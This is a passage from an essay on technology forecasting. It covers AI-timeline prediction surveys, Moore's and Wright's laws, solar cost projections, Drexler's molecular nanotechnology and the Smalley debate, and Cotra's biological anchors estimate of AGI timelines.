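The predictions often differed by more than fifty years. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date for AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%), and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell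 within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake because, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert judgement or on another method, such as a model. Several people, including Good, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong divided the forecasters by occupation, 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away, against 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The groups are small, but the difference is some evidence that people who choose to work on human-level AI expect it sooner.

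The collection has other weaknesses. Muehlhauser found that of the 65 individual forecasts in one version, 18 came from one close circle of futurists and 23 from a single series of interviews. The 1972 survey seems to have counted as one prediction, although it had 67 respondents. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to enter the field and to publish a date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection makes published dates too early by an amount on the order of decades.

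Always predicting that AI is twenty years away isn't necessarily irrational either. If AI had a fixed 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would be twenty years whenever anyone asked. But the early forecasters can't defend their narrow ranges. Good's factor of 1½ excluded a wait of even 31 years.

Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason for wider ranges. People can predict the results of steady work fairly well, but not when someone will have a new idea, and human-level AI might need several new ideas. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for so long that they thought a proof was probably not close. Claude and Alpöge found a proof fourteen years later. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050.

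## Computer chips and solar panels: forecasts from a measured trend

The early AI forecasters had a few working programs but no series of measurements to extend. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, had five data points. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, these showed the number of components on the most economical chips from 1959 to 1964. Moore drew a line through them and extended it to 1975. His forecast became one of the most successful in technology, and extending similar lines for the price of solar power later gave more accurate forecasts than the leading energy models.

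### Moore's argument

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast the number of components per chip that would make each component cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raises the chance of a defect that ruins the whole chip, so beyond a certain number the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. Doubling every year from a single transistor in 1959 gives 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, components in 1975.

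He also checked whether such a chip was possible. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so the 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers were already an inch or more across. He found no fundamental obstacle to making such chips with few defects, and argued that a flat chip has enough surface to stay cool.

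Moore expected cheap chips to lead to home computers ("or at least terminals connected to a central computer"), automatic controls for cars, and personal portable communications equipment. All of these arrived, though he gave no dates. His forecast of the component count was nearly right too. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years after his article, so the count grew about 500-fold instead of the 1,000-fold he predicted.

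### The revision to two years

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these changes increased the number of components about 640-fold, and clever design, which left less of the surface empty, contributed another factor of about 100. Moore thought chips could keep growing and lines could keep getting finer, but little empty space was left, so design could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

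That pace lasted far longer than the several years he had argued for. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, which is about 25 doublings in 51 years. Part of the increase came from making chips much larger.

Other trends that accompanied this one ended sooner. Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller components could run faster without giving off more heat per unit of area. This stopped being true around 2005, so clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead. In the 2010s Intel also began taking more than two years to introduce each new generation of smaller transistors.

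How long Moore's law held depends on what one counts. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the most economical chip, in 1975 he counted those on the most complex chips, and others applied the law to computing speed. The forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling, because chip companies planned their products around it and feared falling behind rivals who did the same.

### Wright's law

The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright had found a different regularity in 1936. As Our World in Data explains, his law relates cost to experience instead of time, and each doubling of experience lowers the price by the same percentage. In symbols,

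cost = a·x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production (everything made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the share of the cost that one doubling removes, or 1 − 2^(−b).

With a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32 and each doubling of total production reduces the cost per unit to 80% of what it was. Ten doublings reduce it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but they require total production to grow 1,024-fold. A factory may go from its first unit to its thousandth within a year, while an industry can take decades to go from a million units to a billion.

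In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. Governments can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it if Wright's law describes the real cause, but not if Moore's law does.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They chose a past date, fitted each formula to the data before it, and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

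The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially too. If it grows by a steady percentage each year, the doublings come at regular intervals and both laws give the same forecast. Solar energy production, for example, grew by 44% a year for about 30 years, doubling every 1.9 years. Costs fell by about 10% a year, or 18% per doubling. Making more panels probably lowered the price, and lower prices probably sold more panels, but these figures can't separate the two effects.

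### Solar power and the experts

In 1956, enough solar cells to generate one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 they cost 82 cents, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Yet the best-known forecasters kept expecting progress to slow.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected the solar cost projections that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, had published since 2001. Even the most optimistic cost projections were consistently too high, and the agency repeatedly underestimated how much solar power people would build. Way and colleagues also examined 2,905 projections by nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The average projected fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a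 year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, 2.6% a year compounds to a 23% fall and 15% a year to an 80% fall. Extending the earlier trend of 10% a year would have given a forecast of 65%.

The modellers can reply that these were projections of what would happen under assumed policies, not forecasts. This is a reasonable defence of the capacity figures, since governments kept changing their policies, but a weaker one of the cost figures, because scenarios that assumed strong climate policies and rapid innovation were also too pessimistic.

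Many of the models already contained Wright's law, but the modellers had added minimum prices and limits on growth, partly to keep the models from projecting implausibly fast construction of solar plants. Real prices repeatedly fell below those minimums. Experts may also have feared looking foolish. After prices had fallen 80% in ten years, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting a fall that large.

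Jing Meng and three colleagues compared experts and trends more directly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). For six energy technologies, they collected the ranges that specialists had given for future costs and produced their own ranges with four trend models based on Wright's or Moore's law. They then checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The trend models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods still overestimated costs in five of the six cases.

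CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that this doesn't prove trend models are better in general. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together, so six of them provide less evidence than six unrelated cases would. Rupert Way, who worked on this study, is also the lead author of the 2022 paper, so a comparison by people with no stake in trend forecasting would be useful.

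Trend forecasts of solar costs can also be too optimistic. Using data up to 2009, when prices had been rising for several years, Nagy and colleagues expected home solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. Electricity from large plants costs about two-thirds as much, which implies forecasts of 4 cents in 2020 and 1.3 cents in 2030. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that large plants averaged 4.3 cents in 2024 and 4.4 cents in 2025. The 2020 forecast was at worst a few years early, but the 2030 forecast now looks unlikely.

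*Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that building a large solar plant became cheaper in 2025 and cost 88% less than in 2010. World solar capacity grew by about a quarter that year, which at a 20% learning rate should have lowered the cost of solar electricity by about 7%, but that cost rose slightly. One such year is well within normal variation, and the price rises before 2009 turned out to be temporary. But the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2026) thinks solar costs have begun to stabilise as the technology matures, and expects them to fall more slowly up to 2035.

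The world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, by the IEA's count (pv magazine, 2026, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*). Solar panels produced over 8% of the world's electricity that year. The agency's latest forecast is for another 3,600 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 gigawatts a year, which would mean no growth in annual additions from 2025. The agency has underestimated solar so often that this forecast deserves some suspicion, though the flat costs make it more believable than it would have been ten years ago.

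### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond measured how quickly trend forecasts go wrong. They made 6,391 forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only the five most recent yearly changes each time. In their model, each year's change is the trend plus a random shock, and the shocks never fade, so a bad year leaves the cost permanently higher than it would have been. The average squared error should then grow in proportion to

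τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that gets worse the further ahead the forecast looks. Taking square roots gives the typical error, shown here as a multiple of the error one year ahead with five years of data.

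| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

These errors compound over time. If a forecast for next year is typically off by 10%, a forecast for 20 years ahead is typically off by a factor of about 2.4 when it is based on five years of data, and about 1.8 when it is based on sixteen.

The actual forecast errors grew with time much as the simple formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Costs also tended to fall more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. By this standard, Moore's few data points justified only a wide range for 1975, and his check of the physics was a better reason for confidence than the trend line.

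Realistic forecast ranges can be very wide even with plenty of data. The method uses 33 years of solar prices to give a middle estimate for 2030 of about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to over a dollar. Farmer and Lafond estimate about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

Their method is a form of the outside view, with other improving technologies as the reference class, but they chose that class partly with hindsight. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting early in a technology's history could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that changing the selection made little difference to their basic results. Even so, Way and colleagues write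 that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for instance, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

### Trends that stopped or changed

The speed of passenger aircraft followed a trend that once looked dependable but then stopped. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 300 km/h. The Boeing 707, which followed in 1958, flew at about 900 km/h, and most airliners still fly at about that speed. If speeds had kept tripling every 22 years, they would have reached about 24,000 km/h by 2024.

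Concorde flew at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, so faster airliners were feasible. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made Concorde burn far more fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying fast over land. Airlines preferred cheaper tickets to shorter flights. Wright's law began with aircraft, but it describes the cost of building a plane, and a steady trend in that cost is weak evidence of how fast planes will fly.

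Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into space closely follows Wright's law, but that around 2010 it began to fall by a larger percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic.

Some trends appear only after researchers search for a measure that produces them. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, studied more than 120 hand-held weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. Projectile energy followed no regular pattern over the centuries, so the researchers combined four properties, including range and rate of fire, into one number, and chose both the formula and the growth curve to fit the data. The resulting number rises smoothly for 800 years. The researchers are open about their method, but a curve fitted this way is much weaker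 evidence about the future than Moore's trend, because Moore could not adjust his count of components to make the line straighter.

### Telling in advance which trends will last

A useful first step is to find out what is driving the trend and how much further it can go. Moore did this in 1975, when he saw that one of his three sources of growth was nearly exhausted. Aircraft designers in the 1950s could have done the same for speed, since they already knew about the drag near the speed of sound. But the limit has to be based on measurement or physics. The solar models also assumed limits, in the form of minimum prices, but Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for them.

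Knowing what makes up a technology's cost also helps in forecasting it. Coal power became cheaper for part of the 20th century as engineers improved the plants, but the improvement stopped once fuel made up most of the cost. Sunlight is free, so nearly all the cost of solar power is in equipment that manufacturers can learn to make more cheaply.

The kind of product may also help predict how fast its cost will fall. Factories make solar panels by the million and can learn from each one, whereas builders adapt each large power station to its site. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology is and how much customisation it needs, then used the ratings to estimate its learning rate. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, 83–100% of the projected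 cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is promising, but the researchers ran the test after the costs were known, and experts rating solar panels in 2024 knew how cheap they had become. Way and colleagues also note that modularity, the extent to which a product is made up of many identical units, explains only a small part of the differences in how fast technologies improve.

None of these checks replaces a long record, which a new technology doesn't have. *The structure of technological learning* shows that early cost forecasts for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water, depend heavily on modelling choices, such as whether a manufacturer learns only from its own design or also from others'. Different reasonable assumptions produce very different forecasts even with the same learning rate, and in an industry's first years there is too little data to tell which is right.

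## Molecular nanotechnology: a forecast from physical limits

In 1981, Eric Drexler, a young American engineer, began to argue that people would learn to build machines that put molecules together piece by piece, and use them to make almost any object physical law allows. Nobody had built anything like these machines, so he had no prices or component counts to extend. He reasoned from chemistry and from living cells, which already contain molecular machines. Nobody has built one of his machines in the 45 years since, though they have not been shown to break a law of physics.

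### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions to bring the right parts together. Living cells have more control. An enzyme holds molecules in position so that a particular bond forms. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, follows genetic instructions to join amino acids in a set order.

In *Molecular Engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed copying these machines and then improving on them. Engineers would first design new proteins that could hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot. These protein machines would need water and mild temperatures, but engineers could use them to build a second generation from stiffer materials. The second-generation machines could work in a vacuum or in extreme heat or cold.

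Chemists couldn't yet predict how natural proteins fold, which was an obvious reason to doubt that they could design new ones. Drexler answered that design is easier than prediction. Scientists have to explain the proteins that evolution produced, many of them barely stable, while engineers can stick to ones that fold predictably. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 1,000 can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ different sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain.

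This prediction came true. By 1988 chemists had designed a small protein from scratch that was more than twice as stable as typical natural proteins of similar size, although the general problem of predicting how proteins fold was still unsolved. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold largely solved that problem in about 2020.

Drexler's book for the general public, *Engines of Creation* (1986), called the second-generation machines assemblers. They would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern" and could build many things, including more assemblers. The plan depends on copying because a single assembler is far too small to make anything useful. Even at a billion atoms a second, it would need about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon. But sixty doublings would turn one assembler into about 10¹⁸, which together could do the same work in under a thousandth of a second.

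In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a factory that would fit on a desk. He later summarised the design in an exchange of letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Conveyors would carry molecules to tiny arms that joined them into small parts, and larger arms would join those into bigger ones. The factory could also make more factories. Drexler expected it to be very productive because small machines work fast. An arm one metre long whose tip moves at one metre per second makes roughly one movement a second, while an arm a millionth as long makes roughly a million at the same speed. A factory of such tiny arms would produce a million times as much for its weight as one with metre-long arms.

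### Exploratory engineering

Drexler used exploratory engineering, which McCray describes in *California Dreamin'* as designing things that nobody can build with current technology. To show that a device is possible, an engineer needs only one design that would work, and can choose one that is easy to analyse and leaves wide margins for error. Drexler compared judging whether a device is possible to judging whether someone could make a clock from zirconium. We can answer yes without designing the clock, because it would be so similar to existing clocks.

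The method deals well with objections that assemblers are impossible in principle. Molecular machinery can be accurate even though heat makes molecules vibrate. Some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion steps, partly because they check the copy for errors. Evolution's failure to produce an assembler doesn't show that one is impossible, because evolution can only reach what develops through small changes, and it never produced jet engines or copper wiring either.

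But exploratory engineering doesn't show how to get from today's tools to the finished device. A stone arch is stable once complete, but until then it falls down unless something holds it up, so knowing how strong the finished arch will be isn't enough to build it. The method also can't predict when the device will be built or whether anyone will fund the work.

*Engines of Creation* says that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and that their emergence "seems almost inevitable". The second claim depends on governments and markets as well as chemistry. Drexler supported it by saying that each step towards assemblers would bring "immediate rewards", and that the technology race would continue whether people wished it or not. These may have been reasonable guesses in 1986, but they don't follow from physics.

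### The expected dates and consequences

Drexler expected assemblers to bring changes "as profound as the industrial revolution, antibiotics, and nuclear weapons" combined. He thought they would help life spread beyond the Earth and let people remake their own bodies. He also warned that waiting to see whether the technology worked could cost millions of lives and "perhaps end life on Earth". Other proponents described more ordinary products. *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an article in MIT Technology Review, described a 100-pound Cadillac and predicted that the ability to make such things was probably a few decades away.

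In 1986 Drexler wrote that these developments would sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", a wide range that runs from 1996 to 2036 and hasn't ended yet. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book he wrote with two colleagues, was even more cautious. Its chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, on the Foresight Institute's website, calls the timetable unpredictable because it depends on where people put their time and money.

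Two years later Drexler told Wired magazine that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", according to a database of predictions at Elon University. He predicted that devices would shrink to molecular size and that a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could match at most a few of those supercomputers.

His followers were often more confident. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, thought an assembler could plausibly be built within one to two decades, and reported that most estimates ran from one to four decades. In 2003 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s (Kurzweil, *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*). The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, expected molecular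 manufacturing "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020" (quoted in IEET, *Predicting the Future*). If "almost certainly" means 95%, the 2020 forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst score.

### The exchange with Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his work in nanotechnology. But in a September 2001 Scientific American article (excerpted on a mailing list by Finney, 2001), he wrote that we would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots.

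Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a robot adding one atom to a structure must also control the neighbouring atoms. He thought this would take an extra arm for each of them. The arms are made of atoms too, and the reaction happens in a space only about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, so they won't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom will often bond to the arm, which then can't release it in the right place.

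Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose own bonds hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without a finger for every atom.

This was a strong reply, supported by the 1981 paper's description of machines that position reactive groups of atoms. But Smalley's reading had some basis in Drexler's popular writing, where he wrote that assemblers will let us "place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement". Laboratory work had also made the finger objections look too sweeping. In 2000 researchers had used the fine needle tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bring about every step of a simple organic reaction.

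Smalley then changed his argument. He accepted that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water, where nothing that water destroys can form. Biology, he argued, can't make silicon crystals, steel or aluminium. He said that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

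Drexler had recognised this limit in 1981, which is why his plan included a second generation of machines. Smalley also overstated the need for water, because the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't work in a watery environment. In 2004 Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water (Foresight Institute, *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*).

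But in the 2003 exchange, Drexler mostly answered by describing factories. He said arms and conveyors would bring molecules together in the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. With well-chosen molecules, he argued, each arm could perform a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switch. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose different conditions or make something else.

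Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but seldom the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "very, very short". This was his best point. Drexler needed only enough reliable reactions to build useful machines, but general principles can't establish how many there are. Chemists have to find out by calculation and experiment, one reaction at a time.

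Smalley went much further, saying that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy amounted to an admission that assemblers could not work. He also accused Drexler's circle of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots. The lack of a plan was a good reason to doubt predictions of when assemblers would be built, but a poor reason to conclude that they never would be. Like Rutherford on atomic energy, Smalley had a reasonable case against one device and extended it to devices he had not analysed.

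Drexler had ended his open letter by quoting Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, but that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. The second half resembles Clarke's law. Molecular nanotechnology has so far taken longer than Drexler expected.

### The National Research Council's assessment

In November 2003 Congress passed a law that called for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules form structures on their own, as water does when it freezes into ice crystals. The study committee decided to consider more ambitious systems too, including Drexler's. Its findings appear in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006).

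The committee found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but that errors limit it. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object that takes a billion steps will contain about a thousand mistakes. Making complicated products therefore requires a way to find and correct errors, as cells do.

The committee said the arguments for Drexler's factories used accepted science but lacked experimental demonstrations of many key ideas. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict what speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems would eventually reach, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. It also calculated that if the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving in size every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around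 2046.

The committee compared this kind of work with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on spaceflight and with studies of space elevators, cables that would carry cargo into orbit. The first satellite flew 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. So even sound calculations about a device that nobody can build yet don't show whether it will eventually be built.

Smalley's "never" and the advocates' "almost certainly by 2020" both came within a few years of the committee's assessment. The assessment fitted the evidence better than either prediction, but it was also much harder to prove wrong because it gave no probabilities.

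### What exists in late 2026

Researchers can now place single atoms. In 1990 two IBM scientists used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name in xenon atoms, which stayed in place only because the surface was extremely cold. In 2004 Australian researchers placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, where strong bonds hold them, and in 2012 a related group made a transistor from one such atom. These methods are slow. A laboratory-sized instrument makes one tiny pattern at a time and works with only a few kinds of atom and reaction.

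DNA has turned out to be a good building material. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech folded a long strand of DNA into chosen shapes, such as a smiling face about 100 nanometres wide, by adding about 200 short strands that pin it in place. Researchers have since made DNA hinges, rotors and a small arm that they steer with electric fields. Billions of copies of these structures form at once in a test tube, but the structures are soft and most need salty water.

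Protein design has gone furthest. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. Researchers using AI now routinely design proteins that bind to a chosen target, and they have designed some working enzymes.

So engineers have largely achieved Drexler's first step. The second, in which protein machines would build tougher machines that could then build almost anything, has hardly begun. Researchers can use microscopes to choose where a reaction happens, but they can't mass-produce anything this way. DNA and proteins form in huge numbers but don't place molecules one by one to build solids like diamond. No system does both, and none can build a copy of itself in the way Drexler described.

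In *My Critique of Drexler* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way to molecular nanotechnology in 27 years, with no sign of acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, his figures imply about 60 to 240 more years. Such percentages are hard to define when nobody knows the route, but his guess is at least based on observed progress.

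### Why nobody has built an assembler

One explanation is that the chemistry is harder than Drexler claimed. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist and pioneer of molecular self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of these ideas had, if anything, fallen as researchers gained real expertise in making very small structures. This is some evidence against Drexler, since people usually become more interested in a promising idea as they learn how to carry it out. But it is only Whitesides's impression, and few chemists have tried to build what Drexler proposed.

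Drexler's supporters tend to blame a lack of funding. The United States announced a large nanotechnology research programme in 2000, and McCray reports that the people who designed it largely ignored Drexler's contributions. An article in The New Atlantis argued that Congress had wanted some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing, but that virtually all of it went to more mundane research. Smalley openly worried that talk of dangerous robots would threaten public support for the field, so he had a motive to distance the field from Drexler.

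The complaint about funding may be fair, but it helps defend only the claim that assemblers are feasible, not Drexler's claim that competition made their arrival almost inevitable. In 2003 he wrote that a country that failed to develop them would be disarming itself. Governments around the world spent billions on nanotechnology, and any of them could have paid for the work the Americans neglected. If research agencies' choices can delay a technology for decades, its arrival was never close to inevitable.

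A third explanation is that the intermediate steps didn't pay for the later ones. Each new generation of computer chips was worth selling, and the sales paid for the next. Designed proteins have been profitable too, but as medicines and industrial enzymes, so companies have a reason to improve those products. A protein machine that adds a few carbon atoms to a speck of diamond would have almost no buyers until it led to something much larger. This explanation seems the most convincing of the three, though it overlaps with the first, because harder chemistry makes every unprofitable step more expensive. Nobody can separate the explanations properly without a serious attempt to build the machine.

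McCray's history suggests why Drexler's circle gave this problem too little attention. He calls Drexler and O'Neill "visioneers", people who combine a vision of a transformed society with detailed engineering studies and then promote both. Drexler had worked as O'Neill's research assistant on space colonies, another plan that was consistent with physics but never became economically viable. McCray writes that such people asked whether a technology was possible, but rarely whether it was needed or commercially feasible.

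Support from programmers also mattered. Much of Drexler's early money came from the software industry, including the founders of Autodesk and Lotus. Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with him, said programmers loved the idea of doing with atoms what they could do with bits. In 1992 the Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the year's best book in computer science, rather than chemistry or engineering. Programmers are used to parts that follow instructions exactly, and Smalley doubted that molecules would behave that way.

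### Whether the record should lower trust in Drexler

Drexler now writes mostly about AI. He argues that people expect a superintelligent AI to be a single agent with a drive to survive because every intelligence they know evolved, and that very capable AI need not take that form. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this work. A commenter asked why anyone should listen to him, and said that a review of predictions seven futurists made in 1995 had ranked Drexler last. He had expected complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients (people frozen after death), minds copied into computers, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026.

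Drexler's defenders replied that in 1986 he had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system, much like the web, within a decade. They also pointed out that he has almost stopped giving dates. In a talk reported by the Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for CO2 emissions*, he said that the time needed to reach his technologies "is unknown". The post's author added that if everything on the 1995 list happened in the next 30 years, Drexler would have been off by only a factor of two, mostly a success. The critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of the items came true by then.

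The factor-of-two defence doesn't cover every prediction on the list. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so even a ship that left in 1995, the year of the forecast, would have had to average more than an eighth of the speed of light to reach it by 2026. If the critic reports the prediction correctly, Drexler made more than a small mistake in timing, and simple arithmetic would have shown how implausible the date was.

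For the other items, it helps to separate feasibility from dates. Drexler's dates have been poor, and any he offers now deserve little weight. His claims about feasibility have done better, since he was right about protein design and nobody has refuted the rest. His claims about AI are mainly that certain kinds of system are possible, so they resemble his earlier feasibility claims more than his dates.

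The critic's strongest argument was that Drexler's earlier arguments about the shape of the future were highly persuasive but badly wrong. *Engines of Creation* convinced many able readers, including Yudkowsky, who made early predictions of his own about nanotechnology. So finding Drexler's essays on AI convincing is only weak evidence that they are right, and it is more useful to look for where his argument depends on what companies and governments will choose to build.

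## Forecasts of AI progress since 2020

People who forecast AI today have a series of measurements to work from, which Drexler and the optimists of the 1950s lacked. Companies and independent testers score each new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and several groups have asked hundreds of people to predict those scores. Many of the dates they were asked about have now passed. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but those who expected little effect on the wider economy by 2026 have been right so far.

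### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person at intellectual work. She assumed that progress depends mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. She had to estimate how many operations it would take to train AGI, and when companies could afford that many.

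Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. Some started from the computation in a human brain and varied with whether the machine had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. The most extreme guess added up the computation in every animal brain since brains evolved. She took a weighted average of the guesses and calculated when the supply would catch up. In simplified form,

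years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth)

Her dates centred on the 2050s.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the estimate in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He credits Cotra with foreseeing that giant data centres would drive progress, but her growth rate was far too low. What matters is effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. Her estimate put AGI about twelve powers of ten beyond GPT-3. Covering that distance takes 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, at the rate she expected, and about 12 years at the actual rate. (Her own date was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

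Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 14 and the second by 59,000. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, a task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

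Cotra's model was also overconfident. By 2026, forecasters typically expected AGI so early that the model had given less than a 10% chance of it arriving by then. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as known numbers instead of giving each a range.

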